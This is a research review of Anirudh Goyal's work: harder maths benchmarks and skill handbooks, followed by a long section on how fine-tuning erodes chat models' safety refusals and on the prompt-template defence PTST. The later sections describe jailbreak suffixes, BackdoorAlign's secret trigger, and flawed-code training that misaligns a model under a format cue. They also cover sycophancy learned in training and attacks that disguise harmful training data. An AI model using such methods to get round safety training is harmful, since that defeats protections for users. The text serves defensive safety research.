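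Vedant Shah, who later led GitSwarm, was the first author of *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), and Goyal was the last author. The team wanted to write a harder test than MATH by requiring two skills from different areas in every question. A model wrote each question, tried to solve it while looking for flaws, judged it against seven criteria and solved it again several times. If all the answers differed, the team discarded the question. Graduate students checked the rest and edited 130 of the final 210 questions.

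One of the original questions asked about the prime divisors of $15^4+16^4$, which a model can find by brute force. An annotator changed it to ask for the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of $23^{17}+17^{17}$. That number is too large to work out directly, but a sum of two 17th powers is always divisible by the sum of the two bases, here 40. So 2 and 5 divide the number, 3 does not, and the answer is $2+5=7$.

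All 25 models did worse on the new set, MATH², than on MATH, and their scores followed a pattern. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of MATH, the square of which is 60.1%, and it solved 60.3% of MATH². Of the 25 models, 21 scored within three percentage points of the square. Shah and his co-authors offer a simple explanation. Let $s_i$ be the chance that a model applies skill $i$ correctly, and suppose that it succeeds or fails at each skill independently. A question that needs skills $i$ and $j$ then has a success rate of $s_is_j$, and for randomly chosen pairs the average is

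$$Y\approx\mathbb{E}[s_is_j]=\mathbb{E}[s_i]\,\mathbb{E}[s_j]=X^2$$

where $X$ is the accuracy on MATH and $Y$ the accuracy on MATH². This would mean that the questions really do need both skills, instead of one skill and a token use of another.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because annotators often picked questions that models had got wrong and made some of them harder, so their choices partly determined how far the scores fell. The explanation also assumes that an ordinary MATH problem needs only one skill, which the hexagon failure contradicts. The largest exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason at length, which scored 63.4% where the square predicts 52.9%. The team thinks that reinforcement learning gives such models more general reasoning ability.

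### From skill names to a handbook

A model can use a skill name to find relevant examples, but the name doesn't explain what to do. In *Metacognitive Reuse* (2025), a project at Meta, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues had models write down the procedures as well. Reasoning models produce long working before they answer, often deriving the same formula again for each new problem. In this method, a model solves a problem, criticises its solution, and then writes short named instructions, or "behaviours", into a handbook.

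In one problem, the model had to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. Either die can be a 5, and the model began to add the two cases. It then used an instruction called "inclusion exclusion", which is to subtract the overlap so that a double 5 isn't counted twice. This gives $\frac{6}{36}+\frac{6}{36}-\frac{1}{36}=\frac{11}{36}$.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote the handbooks, and the team tested them on that model and on Qwen3-32B. For MATH, the handbook had 785 instructions from 1,000 training problems, and the models received those on the same topic as each question. For the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it had 1,457 instructions from 60 older problems, and the models received the 40 closest to each question. The models used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens than without a handbook, with similar or better accuracy.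 This figure excludes the instructions the models had to read, but reading tokens is faster and usually cheaper than writing them.

In a second experiment, the DeepSeek model attempted AIME 2024 questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens, then tried to improve its answers. In the baseline, the model criticised and revised its first attempt. Giving it a handbook from its earlier attempts at the same question raised accuracy by up to 10% over the baseline, at the largest budget of 16,384 tokens. The handbook didn't save tokens here, as the model wrote more than in the baseline. Each handbook also drew on 16 attempts while the baseline revised only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

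The team also used fine-tuning to teach the instructions to four smaller models. The DeepSeek model wrote solutions with access to the handbook, and the team trained the smaller models on these solutions without showing them the instructions. These models did better on AIME at almost every token budget than the same models fine-tuned on ordinary solutions. The solutions written with the handbook were correct only slightly more often (44.4% against 42.7%), so their accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference.

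### Keeping the work itself

GitSwarm keeps the work itself, including the failures, rather than only what a model chose to write down in a handbook. It stores this work in a repository managed by Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their files. Every worker starts with no memory of earlier sessions, looks through the repository and chooses whether to publish one contribution with a list of the earlier ones it used, vote for an existing candidate, or stop if it has nothing useful to add. On tasks without a reliable score, the candidate with the most votes becomes the final answer.

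Shah and colleagues compared GitSwarm with a single agent that they repeatedly told to continue, using GPT-5.5 for both. On 50 tasks from ProgramBench, the test of rebuilding programs, GitSwarm scored 79.4% and the single agent 65.1% at a comparable budget. Adding workers improved GitSwarm's score with diminishing returns, from 73.1% with 100 workers to 79.4% with 500. The perfect Olympiad score is weaker evidence for the method, because sampling many independent solutions and selecting among them with a flawless checker also reached the maximum, with fewer tokens.

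The team then gave 12 workers 72 hours to improve the design of a small language model. Two such runs lowered its loss from 3.147 to about 2.89 on the same amount of training data. One part of the best design began as a failed attempt to use memory from the previous token. Another worker returned to it 49.5 hours later and made it work by extending it to several earlier tokens. A single agent reached a lower loss, 2.690, but mainly by widening one layer and training on almost eight times as much data.

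Histories like this one make it plausible that stored work helps, but they can't show how much. Shah and colleagues propose testing this directly by resuming matched runs from the same candidate, with and without access to the earlier history.

### Does this count as metacognition?

GPT-4's skill labels may reflect knowledge of mathematics rather than of how the model itself solves problems, just as a mathematics teacher can sort exercises by skill without knowing how any particular student thinks. Most of the 2024 controls can't settle this. Skill labels did better than random examples and broad topics, but a good teacher's labels might have done so too.

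Some of the results support the objection. GPT-4's labels also helped Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model from another company, whose accuracy on MATH rose from 26.1% with topic-based examples to 28.4%. The handbook that the DeepSeek model wrote likewise helped Qwen3-32B. Knowledge that helps other models need not be about the model that produced it. When Didolkar and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples sorted by GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell from 53.8% to 51.9%. That drop would fit self-knowledge, but GPT-4 may simply be better at labelling than GPT-3.5.

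Kaur and colleagues got around this problem by swapping skill lists between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both directions. Training data from GPT-4-Turbo gave Mistral-7B a win rate of 38.5% when GPT-4-Turbo used its own skill list, and 32.0% when it used Claude's. Data from Claude gave 25.5% with Claude's own list and 23.9% with GPT-4-Turbo's. Each model therefore did better with its own list, which is the best evidence for self-knowledge in these papers. The evidence is still thin, because GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with Claude's list when the win rates were not corrected for length, and a model may also work better from its own wording. A stricter test would check whether a model's labels predict its own mistakes better than equally good labels from another model.

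Researchers don't agree on what "metacognition" should mean. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found many different uses, some only loosely connected to psychology. Psychologists usually distinguish monitoring, such as judging whether one is likely to be right, from control, such as changing strategy as a result. Goyal's papers fit this broad meaning, since criticising a solution resembles monitoring and choosing a skill resembles control.

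Other tests measure self-knowledge more directly. One of them, borrowed from psychology, uses the ratio

$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

where $d'$ measures how well a model does the task and meta-$d'$ measures how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the information it had for the task, and a lower ratio means that some was lost. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still score poorly. Other researchers test whether a model can report or control its own internal activations, or have it play games in which it must act on what it knows without describing it. The strictest notion is introspection, which requires knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and that no outside observer could have. Skill labels don't meet this standard, because another model can read the same problem and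 label it.

According to the survey, models often report some of their internal states better than chance on these stricter tests, but their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly to moderately, and they are frequently overconfident. In one study, long reasoning improved the answers but made the models worse at judging them. A model that solves more problems with the help of a skill list may therefore be no better at detecting its own errors.

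## How changing the prompt template keeps a fine-tuned model safe

Several studies Goyal took part in used fine-tuning to give a model a new ability, but fine-tuning can also undo some of a model's safety training. Companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes and other serious harm, as part of what they call alignment. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakens these refusals, although harmful data weakens them more. A developer who only wants a better maths tutor may therefore release a less safe model without realising it.

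Kaifeng Lyu, Haoyu Zhao and Xinran Gu led *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), with Goyal and Arora among the co-authors. They found that much of the damage to safety depends on the prompt template, the fixed text and markers around a user's message. They recommend fine-tuning the model without a safety prompt (an instruction in the template to avoid harmful answers) and adding one when the model goes into use, a method they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST).

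### The two templates

The table shows the templates for Meta's Llama 2 chat models when the training data consists of maths problems.

| Part of the template | During fine-tuning | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A marker that opens the user's turn | The same marker |
| Safety prompt | None | "Always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe", plus instructions to avoid harmful, illegal or biased content |
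| Message | "Question:" and a maths problem | "Question:" and whatever the user has typed |
| End | A marker that closes the user's turn, then the correct solution | The same marker, after which the model writes its answer |

Developers usually keep the same template throughout, because models tend to do best on inputs that look like their training data. PTST deliberately changes the template between fine-tuning and use. Meta used a similar idea in one stage of training Llama 2, when it generated safe answers with a safety prompt and then trained the model on those answers without the prompt. Lyu and colleagues instead studied what happens when someone else fine-tunes the finished model.

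"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning" assumes a well-meaning developer who puts the fine-tuned model online with a fixed prompt template. Attackers can send messages but cannot access the model's parameters. GPT-4 rates how harmful each answer is from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer rated 5.

The harmful requests came mainly from two sets, AdvBench and DirectHarm4. AdvBench has 520 direct requests covering many kinds of harm. Lyu and colleagues compiled DirectHarm4 after noticing that some fine-tuned models did well on AdvBench but failed on certain topics. It has 100 requests on each of malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. Because the researchers picked topics on which models often fail, models probably comply with these requests more often than with harmful requests in general. But the requests involve no tricks,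 and a well-aligned model should refuse them easily.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the GSM8K word problems. The figures below are percentages, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned models.

| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Maths accuracy | Attack success on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (not fine-tuned) | No | 20.32 | 2.75 |
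| (not fine-tuned) | Yes | 6.52 | 0.00 |
| No | No | 33.39 | 11.00 |
| Yes | No | 31.59 | 6.83 |
| Yes | Yes | 33.51 | 18.08 |
| No | Yes (PTST) | 30.00 | 1.08 |

When the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing, the model gave fully harmful answers to about 72 of the 400 requests. With PTST, it did so for about four. Surprisingly, using the safety prompt throughout was *less* safe than never using one. PTST lowered maths accuracy by about 3.5 points, but the model still did far better than before fine-tuning, even though the safety prompt had never appeared in its maths training.

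Testing only on AdvBench would have missed most of the problem. For the model that never had a safety prompt, the rate was 11.00% on DirectHarm4 but only 0.26% on AdvBench.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and data. OpenOrca contains general questions with worked reasoning, and ChatDoctor contains conversations between patients and doctors. The next table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4, in percent, with the safety prompt in use.

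| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Safety prompt throughout | PTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, OpenOrca | 0.75 | 21.50 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, ChatDoctor | 1.05 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75 | 27.00 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.50 | 48.00 | 19.00 |

PTST was safer every time, but it never fully restored the original safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave three fully harmful answers before fine-tuning and 18 after it. Mistral 7B still answered almost a fifth of the requests. In discussing Mistral, Lyu and colleagues cite its AdvBench rate of 2.12%, which looks much better than its result on their own harder test. Fine-tuning Mistral with a plainer template that had no chat markers lowered the DirectHarm4 rate to 5.75%, so the choice of training template matters even among templates without a safety prompt.

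The loss of accuracy seen with GSM8K doesn't always occur. After training on OpenOrca, Llama 2 answered 66.04% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a reasoning test, with PTST, compared with 52.95% with the safety prompt throughout. These figures come from a single run.

A developer could also try to limit the damage by stopping the training early. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 2 over six passes through the maths data. When the template stayed the same, accuracy and attack success generally rose together, so stopping early meant losing some accuracy. With PTST, attack success stayed low throughout. PTST had a similar advantage when GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from a larger maths set.

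Using different templates for fine-tuning and use helps keep a model safe, but it works much better if the fine-tuning template contains no safety prompt. The team tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 with Meta's safety prompt and then replacing it with one that includes reminders to be responsible both before and after the user's message. Attacks succeeded 6.92% of the time, compared with 0.17% when the model was fine-tuned without a safety prompt. Two other replacement prompts also left the model noticeably less safe.

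PTST is weaker against jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's refusals. One jailbreak, which adds a string of text found by an automated search, succeeded in 15% of cases against Llama 2 with PTST, and in about 37% when neither template had a safety prompt. Before fine-tuning, with the safety prompt in use, the rate was 2%.

### What examples of refusals can and cannot fix

A more obvious remedy is to include harmful requests and suitable refusals in the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 such examples to the maths problems. When both fine-tuning and testing used the safety prompt, attack success on DirectHarm4 fell from 15.75% to 2.50% in a single run. When neither used it, attack success fell from 11.00% to 0.25%. On this test, adding refusals worked about as well as PTST.

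But the added requests were very similar in style to those in the test, as most were a single sentence asking directly for something harmful. The team therefore built GSM-Danger, a set of 100 prompts that begin like school maths problems and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 with its safety prompt gave no fully harmful answers to these prompts.

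After fine-tuning with the safety prompt throughout, the rate was 38%, and adding the refusals reduced it only to 12%. With PTST, it was 5% without the added refusals and 4% with them. The difference between 12% and 4% is eight prompts in one run, so its exact size is uncertain, and all the prompts ask for much the same thing. The fall from 38% to 5% is much harder to attribute to chance. GSM-Danger is a particularly hard test for this model because its prompts look like the problems the model has just learned to answer every time. Developers can add refusals for the kinds of request they think of, but they can't anticipate every wording.

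### Why it might work

Lyu and colleagues say that their understanding of PTST "remains quite limited". On a conference poster, they suggest that fine-tuning "overloads" the model's behaviour under the training template, so that it treats any input in that format as another task to complete. Under a new template, the model can carry over its maths ability and still follow the safety instructions. If so, PTST depends on the kind of skill combination that Skill-Mix tests.

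This would also explain why using the safety prompt throughout backfires. During fine-tuning, the prompt always comes before a maths problem that the model solves, so the model may learn to answer whatever follows a safety prompt. A differently worded safety prompt could then trigger the same behaviour.

Other experiments confirm that models can tie what they learn to incidental features of the training format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had found that training on such code alone can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. When a fifth of the data was flawed code, the model gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when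 it was told to format its answer as Python code. Because this training data was harmful, the result shows only that such a tie can form, and harmless data may work differently.

The closest evidence on harmless data is about the format of the answers. In *The Effect of Training Data Format on LLM Safety in Fine-Tuning*, a paper in Japanese, Okuda and Tsuruoka (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same how-to instructions written in three formats. Attack success rose from 6.0% before training to 45.1% with ordinary prose, 61.2% with bulleted lists and 72.0% with JSON, a strict format for storing data. Since the content was identical, the format must have caused the differences between the three. These rates are not comparable with those of Lyu and colleagues, because a different judge rated the answers and counted every rating of 3 or more as harmful.

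Okuda and Tsuruoka then tried to keep the format out of the model. They first trained a "soft prompt", a short list of numbers placed before the input, while leaving the model's parameters unchanged, and the soft prompt learned most of the format. They trained the model with the soft prompt in place, then removed it. For prose, attack success fell from 45.1% to 8.8%. As in PTST, the model was trained in one context and used in another. The model also learned less of the task at first. Stronger training made up for this with attack success still at 13.2%, but even stronger training raised attack success to 56.5%. Separating training from use may therefore stop working if the training is too strong.

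The template also appears to matter for safety even without fine-tuning. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that many aligned models rely too heavily on the fixed text between the user's message and the answer when deciding whether to refuse. This doesn't directly explain PTST, because in the main Llama 2 comparison only the text before the user's message differs between training and use.

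Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, explain the loss of safety by how a model's parameters move during fine-tuning, without referring to templates. They trained one copy of a model on harmful examples and recorded the direction its parameters moved. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, its parameters drifted steadily in a similar direction. A safety score fell from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then collapsed to below 1. Some training data may also damage safety more than other data. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), jailbreaks work better after fine-tuning on data that resembles what the developer originally used to align the model.

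Drift and templates could both be part of the explanation, because a change in the parameters can affect a model's answers more under one template than under another. The first table supports this: the PTST model and the model that never had a safety prompt have the same parameters, yet the attack success rate is 1.08% with the safety prompt and 11.00% without it. PTST therefore leaves the damage in the parameters but uses a prompt under which it affects the answers less.

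### Two related methods

BackdoorAlign also makes the prompts in training and use differ, but it is meant for harmful training data. Wang, Li and colleagues designed it for companies that let customers upload data and fine-tune a model on the company's servers (*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, 2024). The company adds a few harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the customer's data and puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens before each request. The model learns to associate the secret prompt with refusing harmful requests. When the model is in use, the company adds the secret prompt to every conversation.

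When the team tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, the model failed to refuse 94.91% of harmful requests. Adding 11 ordinary refusals to the training data reduced this to 34.91%, and adding the same 11 with the secret prompt reduced it to 3.64%, close to the 3.27% before fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method reduced the rate from 75.64% to 14.91%. These rates count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so they too are not comparable with those for PTST. Lyu and colleagues note that developers can combine PTST with defences like this one.

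Unlike PTST, which leaves a request for good behaviour out of training, inoculation prompting adds a request for bad behaviour to the training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate this with training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model later answers in English, though often still in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so the model's general behaviour has to change less during training.

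Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique independently and compared it with PTST in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one task, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, learned to praise users for their answers to maths problems, which were always correct in the training data. The model then tended to agree with wrong answers too. Of seven prompts warning it that the user might be mistaken, even the best reduced this only slightly. In another task, Llama 3 8B learned to give restaurant reviews a higher score if they mentioned ambiance, and a warning when the model was used also made little difference. Inoculation prompting generally did better than PTST in these tests, although some of its prompts failed and small changes in wording could greatly affect the results.

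This was a hard test for PTST because the training data taught the unwanted behaviour. PTST is meant for harmless data and relies on refusals the model has already learned. The comparison shows that a warning added when the model is used can't reliably undo unwanted behaviour learned from the data, but it provides little evidence of how well PTST keeps newer models safe after fine-tuning on harmless data.

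Some prompts can also bring back the bad behaviour that inoculation prompting is meant to suppress, which should concern users of PTST. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against the effects of flawed code could still misbehave broadly when given the prompt "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern in several settings, including some with harmless prompts that resembled the training prompt. This matters in practice because, as they note, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented word as the cue, prompts containing that word brought back bad behaviour, often even when they negated the word. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for such prompts in advance, since prompts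 closer to the training prompt in the model's internal activity tend to bring back more of the behaviour. Nobody appears to have searched for similar triggers in models fine-tuned with PTST, and a test using only the planned safety prompt could easily miss them.

### Limits of PTST

PTST works only if the developer controls the template that reaches users, because anyone who can download the model can leave out the safety prompt. Developers may also choose to omit it. After launch, Meta stopped including Llama 2's safety prompt by default because it made the model less helpful. Lyu and colleagues measured helpfulness by performance on the task the model was trained for. That measure wouldn't show whether the safety prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests on other subjects.

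The method also can't stop someone who wants an unsafe model, because they can train on harmful data and use any template. Screening the data doesn't fully solve this problem either. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes attacks that encode harmful requests and answers so that each training example looks harmless.

The models Lyu and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but the problem persists. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless examples alone can still compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions. They also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely protect against attacks at another. PTST takes almost no effort to try, but a developer should still test the finished model with the safety prompt, without it, and with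 harmful requests written in the style of the training data.

### Goyal's remarks on safety

Goyal's most direct remarks on safety come from papers he wrote with others, including a 2023 comment with Arora about new behaviour in deployed models. With Lyu and colleagues, he called the loss of safety in fine-tuning "a fundamental problem of LLMs" that developers need to consider at every stage of training. They suggested that companies vary the templates during alignment training, so that models become less sensitive to the format and more sensitive to safety instructions. They acknowledged that publishing more examples of how fine-tuning weakens safety might help malicious users, but judged that the benefits clearly outweigh this risk. These joint statements are about particular technical problems and include no estimate of how dangerous Goyal himself thinks AI could become.
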